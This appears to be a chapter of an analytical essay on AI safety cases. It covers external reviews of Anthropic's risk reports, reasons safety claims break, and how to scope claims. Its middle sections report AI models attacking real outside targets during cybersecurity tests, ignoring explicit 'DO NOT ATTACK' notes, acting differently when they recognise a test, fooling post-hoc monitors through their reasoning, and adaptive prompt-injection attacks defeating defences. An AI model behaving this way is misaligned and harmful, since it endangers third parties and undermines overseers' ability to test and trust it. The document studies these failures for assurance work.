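The third review centred on the same survey. In a section of its *Risk Report* (February 2026) on the danger that AI could automate research and development, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not come close to fully automating AI research, that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low. The model had already done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer establish a limit on its abilities, so the first step of the argument relied mainly on the survey.

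The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

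METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why a unanimous survey of sixteen Anthropic employees could not show that the risk was very low. The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to just under 50%, so the result could have been the same if all sixteen had put the chance at 45%. METR proposed adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

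Anthropic had also followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk. This could correct answers that mistakenly overstated the risk but not ones that understated it, because nobody asked whether any of the other eleven had misread the question. METR received only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could read in its title and opening that it would help decide whether the model needed a stricter level of safety measures, and the main question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

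METR also judged the sentence beginning "None of the participants believed" to be inaccurate, saying it counted a missing response as a negative one (METR, 2026). Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered that the chance was below 50%, though Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested writing instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. It also prepared an updated review, assuming Anthropic would correct the sentence.

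METR had missed this error itself in March. In its second review, it objected that "0 of 16" overstated the result, but accepted that all five people had changed their answers. The missing answer was discovered only in the next round, after METR obtained the survey questions and more information about the follow-ups.

Even a better survey would have left gaps in the argument. Progress might speed up dangerously without full automation if AI ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction of research. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other fields, although METR thought it probably would be.

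METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The claim was therefore probably true, but the report didn't support it. This matters because some of the evidence that persuaded METR came from releasing the model, so nobody could have used it to decide whether the release was safe.

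### What reviewers could see and publish

| Review | Access | Developer's influence on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 | The published safety case and a clarification of its main claim | DeepMind could comment on a draft |
| METR, October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal review, written answers and an interview to check them | Anthropic checked the text and changed nothing |
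| METR, March 2026 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic could veto the review; METR reworded one minor issue |
| METR, May 2026 | The survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups and other internal evidence | Anthropic could veto the review; nothing was redacted |

Barrett and colleagues were the reviewers least dependent on the developer, but this made some of their findings ambiguous. They reported that DeepMind's paper included no model of the deployed system and no quantified estimate of the remaining risk, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had these internally. METR, however, could put questions to Anthropic. It would not have learned about the missing survey answer from the public report, and Anthropic rechecked its statement about training pressure only because METR asked about it.

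METR depended on Anthropic for that information. To test the checklist answers in 2025, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, which is reassuring, but one interview is a weak check.

Anthropic's veto means that readers see only the reviews it allows, and even an unused veto gives a reviewer who wants to be published a reason to be gentle. Anthropic reduced the first problem by letting METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had failed to appear. It also let METR publish the verdict that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which suggests that the company was not using the veto to protect its conclusions. METR called the arrangement part of a pilot and wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive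 information but not block a review.

METR has also tried writing the assessment itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated publicly that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers cannot verify that statement, but it is more useful than unexplained redactions.

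### Anthropic's report of August 2026

On April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers (Signal and Syntax, *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review*, 2026). The Trust had not used that power when Anthropic published its next full risk report on August 14 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

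Anthropic published a review that its own model, Claude Mythos 5, generated in 24 minutes with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review acknowledged the conflict of interest and called the report largely faithful, but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had entirely removed an informative incident that the company could have described in outline. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that some of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. The exercise shows that a model with wide access can find real problems quickly, but it is no substitute for an outside review, because Anthropic chose the reviewer, trained it and controlled what it could see.

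The new report also corrected February's. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the transcripts, had staff read the most suspicious ones, and found no clearly concerning misuse. It admitted that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk when it wrote February's report, and raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

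METR could not have caught the forgotten platform in its third review, because it had not examined the sections on chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who read those sections closely could have tested their reasoning and still might have missed the omission, because finding it takes knowledge of how the company operates.

Anthropic also raised its current risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputed this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his claim-by-claim review. He noted that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and argued that the overall risk could hardly be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic could answer that "very low" applied only to unintentional misalignment, but the rating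 would then leave out a risk that the company considers higher.

Mowshowitz also doubted Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would notice seriously misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had recently discovered 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet, including three incidents in which it broke into real websites. Anthropic found these only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is a good objection to general confidence that someone would notice, although monitoring of staff use may differ from monitoring of tests. Mowshowitz would have rated the risk at least "low" and was inclined towards "medium", but noted that none of these labels has a strict definition.

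The August report also reopened the question METR had asked in 2025 about training pressure on written reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's new estimates that the reasoning was accidentally visible to the process scoring the model's work in 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledged that it had believed it had removed almost all such leaks, "only to discover additional sources" when it looked further.

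## Why the next review finds what the last one missed

Late discoveries, such as the extra leaks in Anthropic's training process, have at least seven causes. These involve the reviewers, the system and its tests, or the people making the claim. Several can act at once, so the table lists a sign of each.

| Cause | Sign that it was at work |
|---|---|
| The attacker knows the defence | The defence still stops the attacks from its original tests, and only an attack built for it succeeds. |
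| Reviewers grow stronger | The successful reviewer relied on a tool or skill that earlier reviewers lacked. |
| Reviewers search different places | Earlier reviewers could have found the flaw with what they had, but looked elsewhere. |
| The system or setting differs from the one in the claim | The old result still holds for the old version in the old setting. |
| The test measures a stand-in | The test gives the same result when repeated, yet the system behaves differently in use. |
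| A fix covers one example | The new failure closely resembles one that the developer had reported as fixed. |
| The authors look for support | The mistakes in the argument nearly all favour its conclusion. |

### Attackers who know the defence

Developers test a defence against the attacks that exist at the time. Once it is in use, an attacker can study it, try variations of an attack and keep whichever comes closest to working. That is why MetaSecAlign withstood a fixed set of attacks but failed against the adaptive ones that Nasr and colleagues used. Keeping a design secret gives limited protection, since the same team usually beat another defence, MELON, even without using knowledge of its design.

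### Stronger reviewers and the HAWK signature scheme

HAWK is an experimental digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or file is authentic. An international team designed it to resist attacks from future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The team entered it in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

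In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a better attack on HAWK that one researcher had developed with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Developing it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography.

The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it reduces the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The review therefore showed that a numerical estimate of HAWK's strength was false, but the larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no real system uses HAWK. HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its original strength, which would remove many of the reasons for choosing it.

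HAWK is good evidence that reviewers are getting stronger, but other causes contributed. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of mathematical shortcut would permit an attack and left open whether anyone could find one, so the model had a published lead to follow. Late breaks also happened before AI models could do this kind of work. For example, SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST contest, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

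Strong reviews have become cheaper for non-specialists to get. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports a similar change in hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range AISI had built, a practice network for attackers. A system that "survived expert review" in 2024 was tested only against the experts and tools available then.

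### Reviewers who search different places

Two reviewers of equal ability can reach different results because neither can check everything. During the HAWK project, two copies of the model investigated the idea that led to the attack. One rejected it as infeasible, and the other found a way to exploit it. If Anthropic had run only the copy that gave up, it might well have reported no attack, even though the same model was capable of finding one.

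A target's reputation can also discourage a search. In a parallel project, Anthropic asked the model to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first the model barely tried, and reported that it found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas, it produced an attack on a seven-round version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The full ten-round cipher remains unbroken. Anyone who read only the early reports would have mistaken the model's low expectations for evidence about the cipher.

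### Systems and settings that differ from the claim

Evidence about one version of a system in one setting may mean little for another version or setting. The setting can also not match its description from the start without anyone noticing, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

In these tests, a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic believed its models had no internet access and told them so, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the machines online. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that ship with its products, which it considered safe only because it thought the tests were offline.

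The three break-ins that Mowshowitz cited against Anthropic's monitoring happened in these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed them after a review of 141,006 runs. In one break-in, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

The count rose to four in September, when Anthropic disclosed an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first scan had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts and had missed a batch, which Anthropic came across while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as in the first scan and including much unrelated work. This search, which also relied on automated filters, found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

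A separate incident at UK AISI does not belong in this count, because nobody was mistaken about the models' internet access. AISI had provided it deliberately, although the models' use of it was a surprise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during its tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs.

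Mistakes about a system's setting have caused accidents in aviation. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that when systems have caused accidents in modern aircraft, the fault lay in safety requirements that did not cover all the hazards, never in the verification that the systems met those requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes linked to the MCAS flight-control software, for example, the requirements did not address the danger of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI developers also draw the boundary of the system too narrowly when they assess its safety.

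A new version can also undo an old result. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges at AISI. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it held back, what reason it usually gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
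|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5's clean result did not carry over to two of its successors. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), UK AISI ran these tests with the model's cybersecurity classifiers turned off, so the figures describe the model's own behaviour rather than the full product's.

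### Tests that measure a stand-in

GPT-5.5 scored 0%, the best possible result, on a test meant to show whether a model would refrain from attacking outsiders. But it usually stopped because an obstacle blocked it, so it may have been unable to reach the point where it could attack. If so, a more capable model with the same tendencies would score worse.

Another stand-in for a model's behavior is what it says when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the AISI incident in a simulation and edited the model's notes to make it clearer that its target was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually answer, when asked, that an attack was harmful and out of scope, so it would have passed a test made up of questions. Yet even after 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the notes headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the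 model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it, makes the results harder to interpret. It can bias them in either direction:

- A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in reality, because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.
- A model that realises the test is about its conduct may behave better than it would unobserved.

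GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may be too high. The newest Claude models' rates may be too low, because these models considered the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test.

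In Anthropic's own simulated versions of the incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with AISI's figures of 1% and 0.3%. The results do not conflict, because the two organisations used different scenarios and counted different actions, but they show how much a reassuring number can depend on who designed the test. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Neither set of figures measures how often the models would act harmfully on a real network.

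UK AISI considers it a much harder scientific problem to find out whether models will misbehave when they get the chance than to measure what they can do. A low rate of misbehaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence for a safety claim than a low capability score, unless the developer can show that the model did not recognise the test.

### Fixes that cover one example

A reported failure gives the developer something specific to repair and usually a test to confirm the repair. The quickest fix makes that test pass but may leave similar failures. After the incidents, Anthropic added tests based on them to its pre-release checks. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic admits that its testing probably has other gaps.

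Anthropic also tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning afterwards for sabotage or recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents Anthropic examined, but they missed the one it found most concerning, which involved Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours.

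The reasons in AISI's table suggest why a narrow fix may not last. If a model holds back only because one route is closed, closing a second leaves it looking for a third. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the broader repair AISI made, which included tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs its tests. Nobody has to predict what a model will try next in order to limit its internet access, but somebody has to check that the limits work, because Anthropic had also believed that its tests were offline.

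### Authors who look for support

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Her papers on them include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists the problems she identifies, starting with confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and may explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson has also suggested that a regulator who reads the finished argument starts to think the same way instead of challenging the argument.

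Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, but they accept the criticism about confirmation bias as credible.

Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, was unconvinced. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, he asked why the same bias did not badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs under a different system. A later message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors seem to treat them alike. These are personal observations, but they weaken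 the case that safety cases are worse than the alternatives. They don't show that authors judge their own arguments well under either system.

Anthropic's changing explanation of the incidents fits Leveson's account. In July, Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

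The July report had also expressed some optimism because the newest model involved stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. When Anthropic later re-ran that model from points in the same transcript, the model usually kept attacking.

Both corrections made the models look worse than the first account had. Anthropic says it limited its early analysis to disclose the incidents quickly, which is plausible, and it published the corrections itself. Two errors in the same direction are weak evidence of bias, but the evidence is stronger when combined with the employee survey that METR criticised, in which Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk.

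Developers also have a commercial reason to stop searching for flaws once the evidence looks good enough, because they can't sell a model while they wait for a review to finish.

### Whether broken claims are typical

These causes explain how claims fail but not how often. The record of broken claims may exaggerate the rate, because successful attacks are reported much more often than failed ones. Bug bounties pay people for the flaws they find, and researchers build reputations by finding them.

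A developer with a veto can also filter the record in the opposite direction, by keeping an unfavourable review out of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic again had a veto over METR's work but redacted nothing, and that they changed none of their conclusions. Nobody knows which filter has the larger effect.

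A fair count would require a list of claims fixed before anyone attacked them. Reviewers would put similar effort into each claim and publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. Someone other than the developer or the attacker would then decide whether each claim was false, unsupported, true but read too broadly, or had survived review. Such checking can be slow. Anthropic's model found its AES attack in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

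In NIST's cryptography contests, the candidates are public from the start, anyone may attack them, and the survivors are recorded alongside the failures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA became standards, while several of their competitors proved insecure. The effort is still uneven, because researchers choose which candidates to attack.

Nobody appears to have made such a count for AI safety claims. The closest is AISI's finding that every system whose safeguards it tested had a universal jailbreak, which covers all the systems tested, not only the ones that broke. But it concerns a single kind of claim, and AISI did not pick the systems at random. Older industries have a similar gap. Habli and colleagues point out that the effectiveness of most safety activities is still unknown.

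Selective reporting therefore leaves it unproven that AI safety claims in general usually break. It is a weaker objection to comparisons made on a single defence. For example, it cannot explain why MetaSecAlign did so much worse against adaptive attacks than against a fixed list of attacks.

### Which causes better work can remove

A developer can address several of these causes before release. It can give reviewers full details of the defence, so that outsiders gain less of an advantage by studying it later. It can also check whether a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet, which takes little effort. It can repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or its tools. When someone finds a failure, the developer can look for similar ones before announcing a fix.

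Confirmation bias is harder to remove. A developer can hand the search for flaws to people who succeed by finding them, but if Hobbs is right, some bias will remain in any argument the developer writes.

Evaluation awareness currently has no reliable remedy. More realistic tests should be harder for a model to recognise, but they can also be more dangerous. AISI had given its agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, and the agents used it against real people. Sealing off the test reduces that danger but may make the test easier to recognise. Anthropic describes it as an open research problem to design tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use.

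Other causes remain however good the work is. Reviewers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a later reviewer may try one that nobody has tried before. Customers will use the system in ways its developer did not foresee. Future reviewers will also have better tools. HAWK's designers published their scheme and let experts attack it for two years, but they could not have tested it against a model that did not yet exist.

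## Setting the scope of a claim

A developer cannot foresee every future attacker, but it can write down before testing which attackers and conditions its claim covers. A developer who waits until it has seen the scores can word the claim to make the system look safer than it is. Goemans and colleagues warn of a similar problem in choosing tasks, since evaluators may have an incentive to pick ones the system does badly on.

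### Guidance on wording a claim

Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, an introduction by the firm that created the notation, defines a claim as a statement that people can assess as true or false. One of its examples is "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation". This specifies a phase but not what would count as inadequate, so two assessors could disagree without either being wrong. NASA's guidance on the same notation lets the author attach context to a claim to explain its terms and scope.

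Writers on assurance differ over how precise the top claim should be. The Alan Turing Institute recommends a short, accessible goal at the top, accepts that this makes the goal less specific, and puts the detail in "property claims" underneath. Rushby (2024), summarising a method he developed with Bloomfield, wants every claim to be a precise statement about the system and its environment. A claim may include a probability, such as a chance of failure below 1 in 10,000 each time the system has to act.

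A short top claim does little harm inside a safety case, where the detail sits just below it. It becomes a problem when a company copies it into a launch announcement without the detail. It is therefore safest to state the scope in the sentence that people will quote.

### Eight fields and a worked example

One example is the claim "The model is safe against misuse for cyberattacks," applied to an invented model, M, whose developer is deciding whether to sell access to the public. M has to be small, because the leading models of late 2026 are far too good at hacking for the rewritten claim below to be plausible. The rewritten claim follows the structure of Goemans and colleagues' template, with invented numbers.

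#### System and version

The claim should name the model version and everything attached to it, including tools, memory and safeguards. Otherwise the developer and the reviewer may test different systems, and readers may assume the result applies to the next model. That assumption would have been wrong for GPT-5.5, because two of its successors did not match its clean record in AISI's simulations.

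Claims about "frontier AI" in general are especially hard to scope. The method in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) starts by identifying the system or systems an argument is about. For the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, these include current frontier systems as a category, the political systems that produce them, and future superintelligent systems, which are the hardest to describe.

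In the example, "the model" becomes "M 2.1, with a web browser and a tool for running code".

#### Property

Goemans and colleagues distinguish three things that "safe against misuse" could mean. M might be unable to help an attacker even without safeguards (inability), unable to help because of its safeguards (control), or able to help but reliably disposed not to (trustworthiness). If a reviewer switches off the safeguards and M writes a working attack, that refutes inability but not control. A developer who hasn't chosen one meaning can switch to another after each failure.

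The example is the inability claim that M, even with its safeguards off, does not enable untrained people to find or exploit software flaws as well as a cybersecurity apprentice can.

#### Severity threshold

Unless a safety claim states a threshold for harm, a reviewer can treat a trivial success as a refutation, and the developer can dismiss a serious one as minor. Feakins and colleagues discuss a definition of catastrophe that starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a known fault in a model's goals becomes a hazard only once losses get that large. The question is fair, and readers can ask it only because the definition states a threshold.

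Goemans and colleagues keep their top-level threshold qualitative because nobody can yet turn test scores into a reliable probability of harm. They set numerical thresholds on the individual tests instead. For M, suppose that apprentices with only internet search solve an average of 12 tasks out of 40. The claim fails if untrained people using M do as well.

#### Setting and users

The UK defence standard that AISI adopted defines a safety case in terms of "a specific application in a specific operating environment". For an AI model, Goemans and colleagues ask whether the release is staged or worldwide, and whether users download the model or reach it through the developer's servers. If a safety claim omits the setting, somebody may rely on it for an open release in which attackers can retrain the model. M's developer will sell M only as a hosted service that customers cannot retrain.

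#### Adversary and budget

Almost any safeguard fails against an attacker with enough money and skill, so a safety claim that doesn't specify the attacker is nearly always false if read literally. In practice, the developer will call each successful attacker unrealistic. The claim should therefore state the attacker's assumed skill, time, money and outside help.

It is easy to forget outside help when setting the scope of a claim. Goemans and colleagues point out that a skilled person can build a model into an agent that is more capable than someone chatting with the model, and that novices can use the agent if its maker gives it away. M's adversary is therefore an untrained person working alone, with up to four hours per task, $500 and any software that is free to download.

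#### Effort to draw out the capability

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to perform at its best. A low score may mean only that the testers briefly tried plain prompts, or that the model deliberately underperformed. For the strictest standard, Goemans and colleagues want testers to refine prompts, add tools and agent software, and retrain the model on solved examples until more work brings little improvement. They also want an independent reviewer to read the records. Testers need to do less elicitation when the expected attackers are less sophisticated.

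This field describes the search, not the system, so it belongs beside the claim. If it were written into the claim, the claim would only report a search. M's developer therefore records in an attached note that two testers worked for six weeks, retrained M on solved tasks, and stopped when a further two weeks had raised its score by less than one task.

#### Exclusions

Readers tend to assume that a claim covers whatever it does not mention. If the developer adds an exclusion only after somebody breaks the claim, the exclusion looks like an excuse, and may well be one. M's claim excludes trained attackers, phishing, new kinds of attack, the volume of attacks, and anything M does on its own initiative. Goemans and colleagues list volume and autonomous action as subjects for further work, because their template measures only how far a model raises a person's skill.

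#### Period of validity

A claim without an end date reads as permanent, but better free software could make a novice more dangerous even if the model doesn't change. M's claim runs until June 30, 2027, and ends sooner if the developer changes the model or its tools.

The full claim now reads:

> Until June 30, 2027, M 2.1 does not enable untrained people to find or exploit software flaws as well as apprentices do, even with its safeguards off. These people use M as a hosted service that they cannot retrain, with a web browser, a tool for running code and any free software. They work alone, for up to four hours a task, and spend up to $500 each. The claim fails if they complete an average of 12 or more of our 40 tasks, or match apprentices on a comparable set of tasks supplied by a reviewer. It does not cover trained attackers, phishing, new kinds of attack, the number of attacks, or actions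 M takes on its own initiative. The claim ends early if we change M or its tools.

Letting reviewers supply their own tasks stops the claim from shrinking to a statement about one test. A reviewer can now say in advance what each result would mean:

| What the reviewer finds | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Untrained people using M average 15 of the 40 tasks. | Shown false |
| The apprentices who set the baseline had faulty computers. | Unsupported until the developer measures the baseline again |
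| A professional uses M to break into a power company that had relied on the claim. | True but read too broadly |
| Untrained people average 6 of the 40 tasks and do no better on the reviewer's own set. | Survived, as of that date |

No announcement will include the whole claim, but this shorter version is still accurate: "In our tests, M 2.1 did not bring untrained people up to apprentice level at finding or exploiting software flaws."

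### Claims that come with a proof

Software engineers have written tighter claims than this one. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program behaves as its specification requires. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A hurried reader could take this to mean that 123 libraries are secure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the actual scope:

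- The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are small test programs that call the libraries. Each is a single-threaded program, compiled with all its code in one file for a type of processor called RISC-V.
- Each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check.
- This holds for every input under 64 MB.
- The setting is a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory.
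- The libraries may still have other bugs.

Within those limits, the claim is proved for every case, which testing could not have achieved. Claude wrote the proofs and the proof-checking program Rocq verified them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, though they still have to trust that the mathematical model matches real machines. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications for the targets it could not prove, so that outsiders can see the limits of what it achieved.

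The proof of the seL4 microkernel is an older example of the same discipline. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and one of its jobs is to keep other programs from interfering with each other. Klein and his colleagues (2009) assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of caches and the hardware were correct, and wrote "we prove everything else".

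seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a current and more detailed list. The project no longer has to assume a correct compiler on some types of processor, because a tool now verifies the compiler's output. It still assumes that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct, and its proofs leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. It also assumes that any device able to write directly to memory behaves properly. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which they could. The developers say they know this to be untrue, so the result covers only the channels in the model, and timing is not one of them.

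The seL4 developers insist that assumptions are not limitations. With a complete list of assumptions, a sceptic can examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. According to *Which code is verified?*, a post on the project's forum, the list stays complete because every piece of C code has a proof, is covered by an explicit assumption, or is not part of the kernel.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can handle large neural networks, so an AI developer can rarely offer a proof. But it can follow the forum's rule by giving evidence for every part of its system, stating an assumption about it, or declaring it out of scope. Anthropic's February risk report included none of these for the platforms where contractors rated its models.

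Careless readers can misunderstand even a tightly scoped claim. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns seL4 users that "verified" does not mean free of bugs. A downloaded copy of seL4 may not be verified either, since the proofs hold only for certain configurations, and a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified. In *log who watches the watchers*, the programmer kirancodes had Claude test a verified compression library with about 106 million automated runs. The testing found four inputs that caused crashes and one memory vulnerability, all in code that the proofs did not cover.

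Parties can disagree about what a claim covers, as they did in a dispute over cryptographic software. In February 2026, the company Cryspen wrote that nobody had yet found bugs in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) responded by reporting three bugs, two in the mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute. Cryspen could exclude the specification errors if "verified code" means only the program, although a program that follows a wrong specification is still wrong. The flawed proof would be harder to exclude.

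### Starting from capabilities or from hazards

A developer can fill in the fields from either end. Goemans and colleagues start with what the model can do. The developer lists ways the model might help an attacker and tests the easiest ones, reasoning that a model too weak for those is unlikely to manage anything harder. Buhl and colleagues also start with capabilities. They follow the companies' own safety frameworks and divide their illustrative claim into "red lines", which are capabilities the model must not have. They do not say that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

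Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, object that this approach examines capabilities without considering where the AI will be used. They start from the whole system, including the other software, the hardware and the people who operate it. One of their examples is an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. It might recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Once the engineers identify this hazard, they know what to penalise in training. A list of dangerous capabilities would probably not include this hazard, because a model can give bad advice without any unusual ability.

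Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli, also begin with hazards. The developer describes the system and its context, identifies events that could cause harm, removes the hazards it can and reduces the rest. It then records the remaining risk, and a named owner decides whether to accept it. This work starts before training, so decisions about training data become part of the safety argument. Feakins and colleagues also object that a case confined to catastrophes can leave out lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users.

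Feakins and colleagues' criticism is most persuasive when the developer knows how people will use the system. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot list the hazards of every use, so it has a good reason to look at capabilities first. The two camps are also closer than they sound, since one of the two hazardous events in Feakins and colleagues' own example is "CBRN capabilities", meaning the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their top-level goal, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is no more precise than the claims they criticise.

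For the most capable models, though, starting from capabilities now saves little work. An inability argument no longer works once the model has the capability. The developer then has to argue from safeguards, monitoring and access controls, which all depend on the setting. Since this means describing the whole system, the developer might as well start with that description.

### Narrow claims and the decisions they serve

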